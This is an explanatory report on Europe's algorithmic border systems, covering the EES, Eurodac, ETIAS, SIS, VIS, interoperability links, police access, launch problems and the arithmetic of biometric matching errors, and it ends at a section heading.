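# Algorithmic border control in Europe: biometric databases, risk screening and their effects on people's lives

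## What is algorithmic border control, and how did Europe come to adopt it?

Algorithmic border control is the use of software to help authorities decide who may travel to a country, who may enter or stay, and whom to remove. The software may compare a face with a passport photograph, look up a name in a list of wanted people, count how many days a visitor has stayed, or flag a visa application for closer checks. European governments have built shared systems of this kind since the 1990s. In 2025 and 2026 they switched on two large ones, a register of short-stay visitors and a rebuilt database of asylum seekers and irregular migrants.

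Two imagined travellers show how differently these systems are used. A tourist from Chicago lands in Lisbon and stops at a kiosk, which photographs her face and scans her passport and fingerprints for the Entry/Exit System (EES), the register of short-stay visitors. According to the European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026), her EES file contains her passport details, her biometric data and a log of her entries and exits, and on later trips she needs only a quick check against it. A Sudanese man reaches Sicily on a ship that rescued him from the sea. Italian officers also take his photograph and fingerprints, which they enter in Eurodac, the EU's asylum and migration database, with his name, date of birth, nationality and a copy of any identity papers he carries. According to the Council of the EU's *Eurodac*, people brought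 ashore by rescuers are a separate category, and officers must take biometrics from everyone aged six or over. The database keeps the data for ten years if the person applies for asylum and for five if he has only entered irregularly.

Both now have records that officials across Europe can search. Officials will mostly use hers to check whether she left on time. They may use his to determine which country examines his asylum claim, and it will help them send him back if the claim fails.

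### The basic terms

This report mainly concerns the external border of the Schengen area, a group of 29 European countries that have abolished routine checks at the borders they share and apply common rules at the external one. The area includes every EU member except Ireland and Cyprus, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The United Kingdom is not a member and runs its own systems. Most of the EU databases record only third-country nationals, meaning people who are not citizens of an EU member state.

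Many third-country nationals need a visa for a short stay, which means up to 90 days in any 180-day period. Others are visa-exempt and need only a passport. EU Reporter's *Revised timeline for the EES and ETIAS* (2025) gives the number of visa-exempt countries and territories as 59. The EU plans to make visa-exempt travellers apply online before they travel, through the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which is not yet operating.

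Biometrics are measurements of the body, here mostly faces and fingerprints. To compare two images, a computer converts each into a string of numbers, called a biometric template, and calculates how close the two strings are. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, used for example to check that a passport belongs to the person presenting it. An airport e-gate checks that the passport is genuine, compares the traveller's face or fingerprint with the data on the passport's chip, and then checks that the traveller has permission to enter. If the biometric comparison fails, an officer takes over. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, which looks for a person in a database that may hold millions of others, as when officials search Eurodac for an earlier asylum claim.

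A person writes a fixed rule in advance, for example to flag anyone who has stayed more than 90 days. With machine learning, a program instead uses a large number of past examples to work out how to weigh the data, and even its developers may be unable to explain a given result. The legal scholar Van Den Meerssche (2021), who writes about a "virtual border" of databases and risk tools, mainly analyses machine learning.

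Much of what people call "AI" at the border is of the first kind, or simpler. Counting a visitor's days takes only subtraction, and checking a passport number against a list of stolen passports is a simple lookup. Biometric matching is the big exception, since modern face recognition depends on machine learning, but what happens after a match is usually a simple instruction. ETIAS is harder to classify. *Algorithmic Migration* (2026), from the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, describes "rule-based and algorithmic procedures" that cross-check applications against databases. In *Automating the fortress*, the civil liberties group Statewatch expects machine learning in both ETIAS and the visa database.

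The loose vocabulary has led researchers to group very different tools together. An essay in the online magazine Bot Populi reports a survey of 92 studies of AI and migration in the EU, published between 2016 and 2025. Only 35 concentrated on a specific technology in one or two jurisdictions. The rest tended to treat tools as different as a lie detector in Greece and a document tool in a German asylum office as one technology with one set of risks.

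Even simple software can do harm. A one-line rule, for example, can keep someone off a plane. To assess any claim about "AI at the border", a reader needs to know which tool it refers to and what an official does with that tool's output.

### What the tools do

*Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) reviews the academic literature and sorts the tools by purpose. It defines automated decision-making broadly, to include simple software as well as AI. The definition covers e-gates that open automatically and alerts that an officer considers before making a decision.

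Their first category is biometric checks, and their second is risk assessment, which uses software to assess whether a traveller whose identity is confirmed might still pose a problem. For example, airlines send booking and check-in data to a national police unit, which checks passengers against watchlists and profiles. Unlike most systems in this field, this one also covers EU citizens. ETIAS will screen visa-exempt travellers in a similar way before they leave home.

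The third category, border monitoring, is used to find people nobody has yet identified. Frontex, the European Border and Coast Guard Agency, streams video from aircraft and drones to its headquarters in Warsaw, where specialists watch it. Related software tracks vessels, predicts their positions and flags unusual movements.

The last category is experimental machines that are said to detect lies or emotions. The best-known is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tried to detect deception from 38 features of a traveller's behaviour, such as left-eye blinks and reddening of the face. Researchers ran pilots at borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Yang and colleagues doubt that such machines can work at all, as do many psychologists. No border authority ever put iBorderCtrl into regular use, and it decided nobody's case. It still received a lot of attention from researchers, appearing in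 25 of the 92 studies in the Bot Populi survey.

The map mostly covers the journey to the border, but much of the software is used later, when officials decide asylum or residence cases. Molnar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Migration Management*, describes how Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has tested software that guesses an applicant's origin from dialect, and has used machine translation and automated document checks. Đuković (2025), in *Algorithmic Risk in EU Migration and Asylum Governance*, adds the extraction of data from asylum seekers' mobile phones. These case-processing tools deserve their own category. They affect fewer people than e-gates do, but their results have far greater consequences for those people.

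### How Europe got here

The first database, the Schengen Information System (SIS), began operating in 1995, when the original Schengen countries stopped checking travellers at the borders between them. Each country then had to rely on the others to stop the people it wanted to keep out, so the SIS let one country enter an alert that guards in all the others could see. Some alerts concern wanted criminals, missing people or stolen objects. Others are instructions to refuse a foreigner entry. Statewatch reports that these made up more than half of the million or so alerts on people at the end of 2022.

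Eurodac, a shared fingerprint database, followed in 2003. EU rules make one country responsible for each asylum claim, and the database let officials check whether an applicant had already claimed asylum elsewhere.

*Technology at the Borders* (2025) traces how public debate began to tie migration to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a connection the paper treats as a political construction with little basis in fact. Scholars call this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. The EU founded Frontex in 2004. The Visa Information System (VIS), which holds visa applicants' fingerprints and photographs, started in 2011, and a 2013 law gave the police access to Eurodac. According to Yang and colleagues, all the older databases began with narrow purposes that successive amendments widened.

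Securitisation cannot be the whole explanation, though. SIS was already six years old at the time of the 2001 attacks, and EU governments had adopted the Eurodac law the year before. Both solved administrative problems that open internal borders had created. The turn to counter-terrorism then added new uses for these systems.

In 2013 the Commission proposed a "smart borders" package, with an electronic register of entries and exits and a fast track for frequent travellers. Governments and members of the European Parliament objected to the cost and technical difficulties, and the package stalled. In 2015 about a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe, and that November terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. Resistance then faded, and the EU adopted the EES law in 2017 and the ETIAS law in 2018. In May 2019 it passed two regulations on interoperability, which means linking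 the databases so an official can search several at once.

Building the systems took much longer than passing the laws. The EES began operating on 12 October 2025, eight years after its adoption. It officially covered every external crossing point from 10 April 2026, but states could still relax the checks during a grace period that ended on 6 September. Corry (2026), in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*, reported that nine states then received permission to delay full enforcement further.

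The new Eurodac went live on 12 June 2026, together with the first linking components, according to eu-LISA's *New Eurodac enters operation*. The Star's *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* (2026) reported faults on its first day. ETIAS has not launched. Ministers had settled on the last quarter of 2026, but in August the EU postponed it with no new date, a delay that Travel Extra's *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (2026) attributes to technical trouble with the EES. In October, Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) still listed no launch date. The EU is nevertheless expanding its plans. On 1 December, negotiators for the member states and the Parliament reached a provisional deal on an EU digital travel application, according to the Council of the EU's *EU agrees on digital travel system to make travel easier* (2026).

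Several bodies share the work. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the laws and monitors how states apply them. The agency eu-LISA builds and runs the central databases. Frontex supports national border guards, analyses risks and houses the central unit for ETIAS. Europol, the EU's police agency, can search several of the databases for criminal investigations. National authorities, such as border guards, consulates and asylum offices, still decide whether to admit, refuse or remove a particular person.

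### The official case

The Commission's four main reasons for the EES are to catch identity fraud, detect people who overstay, improve security and make crossings faster. The reasoning is sensible enough. Under the old method, guards had to add up the days between ink stamps in a visitor's passport to work out how long the visitor had spent in the area, and a traveller with a second passport could start a new count. *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* (Wahl, 2026) mentions a person in Romania who was travelling under two identities and had already been refused entry several times, which guards would probably have missed if they had relied on stamps.

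Eurodac's aims have widened. The Brussels think tank EPC (2025) describes a shift from working out which country must examine an asylum claim towards tracking irregular arrivals and onward movement within the EU, at a time when governments also want to increase returns.

The early figures are weaker evidence of the EES's effect than officials suggest. *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*, a Commission statement reproduced by PubAffairs Bruxelles, reports that by 10 April 2026 the EES had registered more than 52 million entries and exits and over 27,000 refusals, almost 700 of them of people whom authorities considered a security threat. But the EES did not necessarily cause the refusals it recorded. Of the 19,985 refusals that eu-LISA counted in the first quarter of 2026, the largest group, 7,202, concerned travellers who had not sufficiently justified the purpose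 and conditions of their stay. Guards could already make that judgement when they stamped passports by hand. The 4,353 refusals of travellers who had used up their permitted days are better evidence, because the EES is designed to count those days. eu-LISA published no figure for overstayers for that quarter because the system had not yet recorded every entry and exit.

It is also unclear how quickly the system processes travellers. The Commission says registration takes 70 seconds on average and promises quicker checks on later visits, but Corry reports that airlines warned of missed connections and crowded terminals.

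Under visa policy, authorities judge people by their passports. Defenders of algorithmic border control argue that if authorities knew more about each applicant, they could judge the individual instead, which might help a trustworthy person from a poor country. Statewatch reports this argument but responds that people could still be excluded by class and wealth.

### The critics' thesis

Critics mainly argue that these systems sort populations. The strongest form of the argument, which the essay in Bot Populi comes closest to stating, would apply even if the software made no mistakes. European visa rules already let citizens of rich, mostly white countries travel freely and hold back most others, a division the essay traces to the end of empire. People who cannot get a visa cannot board a plane, and Statewatch argues that, as a result, practically everyone who receives protection in the EU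 has had no regular way to come and ask for it. They arrive by boat or on foot, and the databases then register them as irregular.

The essay catalogues 62 claimed uses of AI in migration and finds that they fall mainly on asylum applicants. Asylum applicants face security screening, surveillance and prediction, while people applying to study, work or naturalise mostly encounter tools that speed up routine approvals. Control also now starts earlier, with checks at booking or before departure, a shift that oiip's *Algorithmic Truth-Making* examines. Critics argue that better accuracy would fix none of this, because the systems would still treat people as suspects.

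This is a serious argument, but it contains several claims, and some could be true without the others. European border policy may treat people unequally by origin even if the software makes little difference to who gets in. The essay's author insists that the suspicion came first and the automation later, so a critic could reply that the real problem is visa and asylum law. The author answers that automation changes the scale, because officials once had to read files one by one, while software can subject thousands of people to the same suspicion with hardly anyone looking. Whether it has done so in Europe depends on what each tool changed when it arrived, compared with officials reading paper files.

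## Which databases record travellers and migrants, and how are they linked?

The EU has built, or is still building, six central databases about people who visit, apply for a visa or asylum, or come to the attention of its police and courts. Four were operating in December 2026. The fifth, ETIAS, which will screen visa-exempt travellers in advance, has no launch date. The sixth, the European Criminal Records Information System for third-country nationals (ECRIS-TCN), is an index of foreigners whom courts in the EU have convicted. In June, the European Commission's *Interoperability* (2026) still listed it as a future system.

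| Database | People recorded | Main data | Kept for | Who may search it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | Wanted, missing or vulnerable people; foreigners under an entry ban or an order to leave | Name, reason for the alert, instructions; photograph and fingerprints where available | As long as the alert serves its purpose, with a review after one to five years | Border guards, police, customs, visa, immigration and judicial authorities; Europol; Frontex teams | Operating since 1995 |
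| VIS | Applicants for short-stay visas; a 2021 law adds long-stay visas and residence permits | Application details, photograph, ten fingerprints, decision | Five years | Visa, border, immigration and asylum authorities; police and Europol for terrorism and serious crime | Operating since 2011 |
| Eurodac | Asylum applicants, irregular entrants, people rescued at sea, people staying irregularly, resettled refugees | Face, fingerprints, identity details, copy of a document, progress of the case | Ten years for asylum applicants, five for irregular entry or stay | Asylum, immigration and visa authorities; police and Europol for terrorism and serious crime | Operating since 2003, rebuilt in June 2026 |
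| EES | Third-country nationals on short stays, and those refused entry | Passport details, face, four fingerprints (from visa-exempt visitors), entries, exits and refusals | Three years after the last exit or refusal, five if no exit appears | Border, visa and immigration authorities; police and Europol for terrorism and serious crime | Operating since October 2025, with checks still incomplete in places |
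| ETIAS | Visa-exempt travellers | Passport and contact details, education, occupation, answers about convictions; no biometrics | Up to three years for an authorisation, five after a refusal | ETIAS units, border and immigration authorities; police and Europol for terrorism and serious crime | Not launched |
| ECRIS-TCN | Third-country nationals with a conviction in an EU country | Identity details, fingerprints, the convicting country | As long as that country keeps the criminal record | Criminal-records authorities, Europol, EU prosecution bodies | Not yet operating when the Commission last listed the systems, in June |

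The effect of a match depends on the database. An SIS alert carries an instruction, such as to arrest someone or refuse them entry, which the officer who finds it is supposed to follow. A match in VIS or Eurodac only gives an official some of the person's history, which the official must then interpret. ECRIS-TCN will show which country convicted a person but hold no details of the crime, so a court must request the record from that country.

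### How one search reaches several databases

EU governments built these systems at different times and for different purposes. The Commission argues that a border guard or police officer who searched them one by one could miss connections between their records. The two interoperability regulations of 2019 are meant to fix this with four shared components.

An official enters a name, passport number or fingerprint into the European Search Portal, which sends the query to every system that the official has the right to use. The portal also searches Europol's data and the databases of Interpol, the international police organisation, but without giving Interpol the traveller's details. That restriction matters to refugees, because a hostile government can report a dissident's passport to Interpol as stolen in the hope of learning where it is used.

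If the query includes a face or a fingerprint, the shared Biometric Matching Service compares it with biometric templates from the different databases. The service stores these templates in one place, so that one piece of software can search them all.

The Common Identity Repository holds the details that establish who someone is, taken from every system except SIS. For an asylum applicant recorded in Eurodac, these are fingerprints, face, names, nationality, date and place of birth, sex and document number. The place where he applied, the outcome of his claim and any security warning stay in Eurodac's own central system, where fewer officials can see them.

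The Commission stresses that the repository keeps the records "logically separated". They sit in a common store, but each is labelled with the database that owns it, and the software shows officials only what they are allowed to see. The repository collects no new data, but it lets authorised officials check whether the EU has any record of a person, where previously they had to check separately for an asylum claim or a visa application.

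The Multiple-Identity Detector goes further by creating new information about people. *CHAPTER V Multiple-identity detector*, the part of the 2019 law that governs it, requires a search whenever an official creates or updates an EES file, a visa application or an SIS alert about an entry ban or a return. ETIAS applications and new Eurodac records will also trigger a search. The detector checks the other databases for the same biometrics, identity details or travel document, and stores a coloured link between any matching records.

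| Link | When it appears | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| White | The records agree, or an official accepts that one person has a good reason for two identities | Later searches treat the records as one person's |
| Yellow | The records conflict and nobody has checked them yet | An official must examine them |
| Green | An official concludes that the records belong to two different people | Later searches show that they are different people |
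| Red | An official concludes that someone is using an identity or a document without justification | Other authorities can see the warning |

For example, a woman from Kosovo might have applied for a visa in 2023, so VIS holds her fingerprints under her maiden name. Kosovans have not needed a visa since January 2024. After marrying, she flies to Vienna on a passport in her new surname, and the EES takes her fingerprints there. Because they match the visa record but the surnames differ, the detector creates a yellow link. The border officer must start the check while she is present and give her a chance to explain. The law sets a 12-hour limit for this, but only "where possible". If the officer accepts her marriage certificate, the link turns white.

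If the officer does not believe her, the link turns red. Any authority with access to even one of the databases can then see that the red link exists and which systems it connects. The officer must normally tell her about the link in writing, with a reference number and the address of a web portal, and no authority may penalise her because of the link alone. It is hard to say how much that last rule protects her, since an officer who sees a red link will presumably look harder at everything else.

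European Union rules on when two identities count as similar are meant to limit the number of yellow links, because of the burden these place on travellers and officials. Women who take a husband's name will probably get disproportionately many yellow links, as will people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.

This is still mostly a design. When eu-LISA launched the new Eurodac on 12 June 2026, it announced that the portal, the repository and the matching service had started operating with it, but did not mention the detector.

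### A visitor in the EES

The process is fairly simple for the tourist from Chicago, described in the first section at a kiosk in Lisbon. The software looks for a file under her passport and finds none. It then compares her face and fingerprints with those of other visitors, in case she has come before under another name, and an officer checks her against SIS. If the officer admits her, the EES creates a file with the date and place of her arrival.

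Each day, the software counts the days the traveller has spent in the Schengen area during the last 180, including the current day and the days of arrival and departure. Suppose she stays from 1 March to 29 April, which is 60 days, and comes back on 1 July. Her spring days all still count, so she has 30 of her 90 days left and must leave by 30 July. If the EES has no exit recorded for her after that date, it adds her to a list of overstayers for the national authorities. She could then face an entry ban. British travellers, who have been in the same position since Brexit, risk a ban of up to three years, according to the British consumer group Which? in its *Entry/Exit System update* (2026).

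For visitors who need visas, the EES stores a facial image but relies on the fingerprints they gave for VIS when they applied. Since 10 April, airlines, shipping lines and international coach companies have also had to check before departure whether a passenger with a single- or double-entry visa can still use it, according to eu-LISA's *Entry/Exit System fully deployed across the EU* (2026). The company learns whether the passenger meets the conditions but does not see the travel history.

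### An asylum applicant in Eurodac

The Sudanese man in Sicily goes through a longer procedure. Since 12 June 2026, when the EU's new asylum and migration laws took effect, irregular arrivals must first undergo screening, which can take up to seven days at the external border. Officials check his health, look for signs that he is vulnerable, try to identify him, take his biometrics and search the databases for evidence that he is a security threat. They then refer him to an asylum or return procedure.

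The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which governs the new Eurodac database, gives national officers 72 hours to send a migrant's data. Eurodac automatically compares the migrant's fingerprints with those sent by other countries. Officials compare facial images only if the fingerprints are missing or too poor to use, because lawmakers considered fingerprints more accurate. If the migrant then applies for asylum, the officers send a second record, and Eurodac links the two in a sequence. This is partly so that applicants can be counted, since the old system could count only applications and recorded a person who applied in three countries three times.

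If he travels on to Germany and applies again, his fingerprints produce a hit, and German officials receive everything Italy recorded. They can then ask Italy to take him back. The old Eurodac could also show that he had applied elsewhere, but its records had no names, only fingerprints, sex, a reference number and a few dates and places. The new records include his aliases, his nationality and, if he has one, a scanned identity document. Lawmakers wanted the scan mainly because a country that plans to deport someone must first persuade another government that he is its citizen.

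Officials add to the record as the case proceeds, noting which country is responsible for the person, whether he ever had a visa, whether he has lost his case and the right to remain, and when he left. They can also attach a security flag if he is violent or unlawfully armed, or if there are clear indications that he is involved in terrorism or other serious crime. They must delete the flag if they later conclude that he is no longer a threat.

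His record may matter long after he has left. A consulate that handles a later visa application can consult Eurodac if the automatic search produces a hit, and the national ETIAS offices will be able to do the same for travellers who need no visa. In 2035, a visa officer could still see a failed claim in Italy, though the law does not require the officer to refuse him.

The minimum age of six is new; it was previously 14, according to Université Côte d'Azur's comparison of the old and new rules. One stated reason for the change is to protect children, since a record may help officials identify a child who goes missing from a reception centre. Only officials with special training may take a child's biometrics. A relative must accompany the child if one is present; otherwise, a representative or another trained person must do so. If officials cannot tell whether a child has turned six, they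 must assume the child has not.

The law forbids any form of force against a minor who refuses to give fingerprints, but its next sentence allows "a proportionate degree of coercion" as a last resort, where EU or national law permits it. National law and practice therefore determine what an officer may do if, for example, a seven-year-old clenches her fists.

Eurodac also covers more groups of people than it used to. The old database held records on asylum applicants and people caught crossing the external border irregularly. Eurodac now also keeps the fingerprints of people found living in a country without permission, which officials could previously only check against the database. The European Parliament's *Eurodac Regulation* also covers people rescued at sea, refugees whom governments bring in through resettlement schemes, and beneficiaries of temporary protection, the status the EU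 gave to people fleeing Ukraine.

Ukrainians are exempt from the database because the Commission had already set up a separate platform for them, and lawmakers decided to leave them on it. This was a practical decision, but it leaves one of the largest groups of refugees in Europe out of a database that includes children rescued at sea. For any future group with the same status, data collection starts in 2029.

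### How the launches went

The 2017 law required every country to start using the EES at every crossing point on the same day. By 2025, some countries had still not notified the Commission that they were ready, and according to a text from the Council of the EU, a full simultaneous start would endanger the system and the flow of passengers. Lawmakers therefore allowed a gradual start over 180 days from 12 October 2025. For the first 60 days, countries could run the system without biometrics.

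The EES first caused serious problems over Christmas. According to Biometric Update's *EU countries allowed temporary suspension of EES after rollout complete in April*, passengers at Lisbon airport faced seven-hour delays, and early in 2026 Portugal stopped the biometric checks there for three months. Queues continued after the EES was declared complete on 10 April. That month a flight from Milan to Manchester left without more than 100 of its passengers, who were still waiting at the border, and the travel editor of Which? watched people miss flights at Palma.

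For 90 days after 10 April, with a possible extension of 60 more, governments could suspend part of the EES procedure when queues became too long. The Connexion's *French border checks* puts the limit at six hours at a time, during which guards still had to record passport data. The system could therefore still count a traveller's days of stay, as stamps had allowed, but without the biometric comparison that catches a person with two passports.

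*EES biometrics still on hold at Dover crossing to France* (Rowland, 2026) reported that travellers using Dover, the Channel Tunnel and Eurostar would give no biometrics over the summer, because the pre-registration kiosks were not expected to work before September. In August, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026) reported that authorities elsewhere were having to switch the EES off when too many people arrived at once.

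By then, nine European countries were pressing the EU to ease EES border checks, as Euronews reported in July in *Nine European countries urge EU to ease EES border checks* (2026). Biometric Update's *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains* lists the signatories of their joint letter: Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland. They wanted to keep the right to suspend checks after 6 September. The Commission had ruled out a general extension, but nine states then received extra time informally, with no end date, according to Liang (2026) in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*.

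Which? lists the same nine countries as ones that may still be pausing checks. The Commission has not confirmed the list. Its spokesman, Markus Lammert, said only that it was in "close and constructive contact" with a few member states that had difficulties. Travellers therefore have no official way to find out where the law applies in full, and Which? advises its readers to accept a passport stamp whenever an officer offers one.

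Airlines and airports were still unhappy in October, when they proposed six changes. Liang (2026), in *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*, summarises these as simpler biometric checks and more registration before travel. The EU has an app for pre-registration, but Which? found that only Sweden and Portugal accepted it. Car passengers at Dover were still not giving biometrics.

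Eurodac's launch drew less attention than the EES's, despite faults on the first day, because the people it registers are less visible than the tourists in the EES, who complain to newspapers when they miss flights. An asylum applicant whose registration fails waits in a reception centre, and any delay will show up later, if at all, in figures on asylum procedures.

### What the EES figures count

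Border guards entered 8,180 refusals in the EES between its start on 12 October and the end of 2025, according to eu-LISA's first annual report. They entered another 19,985 in the first quarter of 2026. By the summer, the Commission was citing nearly 44,000 refusals as proof that the system worked. Refusals were rare, at roughly one for every 1,900 of the 52 million entries and exits that the EES had registered by April.

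We can infer little about travellers from the increase, because the number of crossing points using the system was rising at the same time. Poland accounted for 2,760 of the refusals in 2025, a third of the total, while Spain, one of the most visited countries in the world, accounted for four.

The most common ground for refusal in 2025 was failure to justify the purpose and conditions of the stay, for example because the traveller could not show a hotel booking or an invitation. eu-LISA's table records 2,576 such refusals, 31 per cent of the total. Its text attributes them to "no appropriate travel documentation", which could suggest that these travellers lacked passports, but the table shows that only 265 people had no valid travel document.

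Across both periods, guards refused 304 people for false documents, visas or permits, about one in 93 refusals. That is a small number for a system promoted first as a way to fight identity fraud. It may understate the system's effect on fraud, since guards could have refused someone with a second identity on another ground, such as an existing entry ban. SIS alerts account for 3,748 refusals, more than twelve times as many as false papers, but guards could already search SIS when they stamped passports by hand.

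The figures by nationality for early 2026 are relevant to the critics' claim that border systems sort populations. Ukrainians received 4,771 refusals, almost a quarter of the total, followed by Albanians with 2,245 and Moldovans with 1,706, while Americans received 158. Authorities also recorded 11,885 decisions to let a visitor stay longer, of which 6,565, more than half, went to Americans and 184 to Ukrainians.

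The EES records the results of border arrangements that it did not create, so these figures are not evidence of an algorithm at work. Many Ukrainians arrive over the Polish land border, where guards were already using the system. The law also allows longer stays under old bilateral agreements with particular countries, which helps to explain the American total. eu-LISA does not give the number of travellers of each nationality, so nobody can calculate from its report how likely a Ukrainian or an American was to be turned back.

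eu-LISA counted 492,345 people exempt from giving fingerprints in late 2025 and 978,940 in the first quarter of 2026. The exemption covers children under 12 and people who physically cannot give fingerprints. eu-LISA does not separate the two groups, so the totals do not show how many adults had fingerprints the scanners could not read. They also do not show how many travellers crossed without giving biometrics because a country had switched off their collection. Outright refusal was very rare, and guards turned back 30 people across the two periods for declining to give biometrics.

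Neither report includes a count of overstayers, because a tourist who left on time appears to have overstayed if the departure wasn't recorded. Reports on the period after 10 April are supposed to include overstays, but their quality will depend on how carefully guards recorded passports during the summer suspensions.

### Police, Europol and foreign governments

Police can now search Eurodac, a database built to allocate asylum claims. This makes it a clear case of function creep, the use of a system beyond its original purpose. Peers (2024), a law professor, traces the current version to a 2016 Commission proposal made in response to what he calls the "perceived refugee crisis". The purposes the European Union (2024) gave the new database include tracking and returning irregular migrants, protecting children and investigating serious crime.

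In 2005 the Commission took a stricter view, arguing that the threshold for police searches should be much higher for Eurodac than for criminal databases because the people in Eurodac have a clean record. The 2024 law quotes this argument in support and keeps some limits on police access. Investigators must be working on terrorism or on a listed serious offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A separate verifying authority checks that each request meets the conditions and forwards it. Europol must follow the same steps with its own staff. Investigators need further grounds to use the data of a child under 14 against that child.

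The weak point is that the EU rules do not require a judge to do the checking. The verifying authority may belong to the same organisation as the investigators, as long as it takes no instructions from them. This can work, but it depends on officers being willing to refuse their colleagues' requests.

Interoperability lets an investigator first search the Common Identity Repository to find out which databases, if any, hold a record of a suspect. The search returns only the databases' names, and the investigator has to apply under a database's own rules to see its record. The Commission argues that this leaves the existing safeguards unchanged. That is formally true, but if the results include Eurodac, the investigator knows without seeing the record that the suspect has probably sought asylum or entered irregularly.

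Where national law allows it, police can also use the repository for ordinary identity checks. An officer who stops someone without papers, or who doubts the papers, can take that person's fingerprints and search the repository to identify them. The officer needs neither suspicion of a serious crime nor the person's consent. On consent, the Commission says that people learn of this possibility when they are first recorded in one of the databases. Most EU citizens are not in the repository, so the same check can reveal much more about a foreigner than about a citizen.

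Defenders reasonably object to the term function creep, because Parliament and the governments debated each extension and passed it as law, not in secret. In the EES and ETIAS, the law allowed police access from the beginning. There is also a clear case for letting detectives identify a murder suspect from a fingerprint that a public authority already holds. But people can only take account of the rules in force when they give their fingerprints. Someone who claimed asylum in 2012 gave fingerprints to a database that the police could not search, but a year later the law changed to allow police searches.

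Foreign governments may be the next to gain access to this data. The interoperability laws generally forbid officials to pass personal data from the shared components to countries outside the system. But the United States wants countries whose citizens can visit it without a visa to sign "Enhanced Border Security Partnerships", which would let American officials check travellers against those countries' own biometric records. The deadline it set is the end of 2026. In July 2025 the Commission asked EU governments for permission to negotiate a framework agreement, under which each country would settle the details with the United States.

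That September, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that this would be the first EU agreement to share personal data, including biometrics, on a large scale for another country's border and immigration control. Foreign border guards would look up Europeans' fingerprints. If EU governments refuse, their citizens could lose visa-free travel to the United States.

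## How accurate is biometric matching, and who bears its errors?

Every EU database described in the last section except ETIAS relies on software to judge whether two face images, or two sets of fingerprints, belong to the same person. The software gets only a tiny share of comparisons wrong, but a single search can involve tens of millions of comparisons, and some groups suffer far more of the errors than others.

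### From an image to a match

Facial recognition software first finds the face in a photograph and aligns it. A neural network, a machine-learning program trained on a large number of faces, then produces a template. The software compares two templates and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the two images as belonging to the same person. Fingerprint matching follows the same steps, though its templates traditionally record the points where the ridges of the skin end or divide.

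Each developer uses its own scale for similarity scores, which are not probabilities, and products differ greatly in quality. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, while two from 2014 failed to match them.

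The operator of the system chooses the threshold. Raising it makes the software less likely to match two strangers but more likely to fail to match two samples from the same person. Lowering it has the opposite effect. A better algorithm can reduce both kinds of error.

Verification, the one-to-one check, has two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

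Identification, the one-to-many search, has two error rates of its own. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them.

For the EES, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) fixes a rate for the first kind of error and caps the second:

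| Task | Wrongly joining two people | Failing to recognise someone |
|---|---|---|
| Verification by fingerprint | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | Under 0.5% |
| Verification by face | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | Under 1% |
| Identification by fingerprint | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | Under 1.5% |
| Identification by fingerprint and face together | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | Under 1% |

### How the errors add up

According to eu-LISA's annual report for 2025, the EU's Visa Information System (VIS) held 45.7 million sets of fingerprints and handled 8 million biometric searches that year, or about 22,000 a day.

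Suppose that VIS wrongly matches an applicant to someone else's record in 0.1 per cent of searches, the rate in the EES rules. This is a reasonable assumption because both databases now use the shared Biometric Matching Service. Suppose also that no applicant is already in the database, which overstates the problem because many have had visas before. Consulates' searches would then produce 22 false matches a day, or about 8,000 a year.

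If the software compares each new set of fingerprints with every stored set, and each comparison carries the same small risk of a false match, the false positive rate for a search is roughly the false match rate multiplied by the number of records, so doubling the size of the database roughly doubles the number of false positives.

| Fingerprint sets | Threshold | Searches returning a stranger | Number per day |
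|---|---|---|---|
| 45.7 million (reported) | Starting point | 0.1% (assumed) | 22 |
| 91.4 million (assumed) | Unchanged | 0.2% | 44 |
| 45.7 million (reported) | Strict enough to cut false matches tenfold (assumed) | 0.01% | About 2 |

The stricter threshold in the last row would also make the software miss more people who really are in the database.

By the same formula, a threshold that suits an e-gate would be useless for a search. At one false match in 2,000, the rate for EES verification, a search of 45.7 million records would return nearly 23,000 false matches. To keep the share of searches that return a false match at 0.1 per cent, the software must make only about one false match in 46 billion comparisons. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) sets out this arithmetic and notes that it does not apply to every product. Some newer algorithms search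 without comparing every record, and their false positives may not grow with the database.

Honest people who fail verification are probably a larger group. VIS handled 7.5 million one-to-one checks in 2025. Assuming that all of them concerned genuine visa holders and that the software wrongly rejected 0.5 per cent, about 100 people a day would have failed.

There appear to be no published error rates for the EES in operation to replace such assumptions. The Commission's decision requires eu-LISA to measure accuracy at least monthly, on samples from real border crossings. To identify false matches, the software leaves a traveller's own record out of the search, so any match it returns must be false. But eu-LISA's quarterly statistics do not cover matching errors, and the EES indicators in its annual report give the system's availability, 98.13 per cent, but no error rates.

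Independent European tests are also scarce, so the best evidence on who bears the errors currently comes from American photographs. eu-LISA's *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU* says that public authorities rely mainly on NIST, and proposes a European store of test data that would reflect the people and conditions at European borders.

### Whose faces the software confuses

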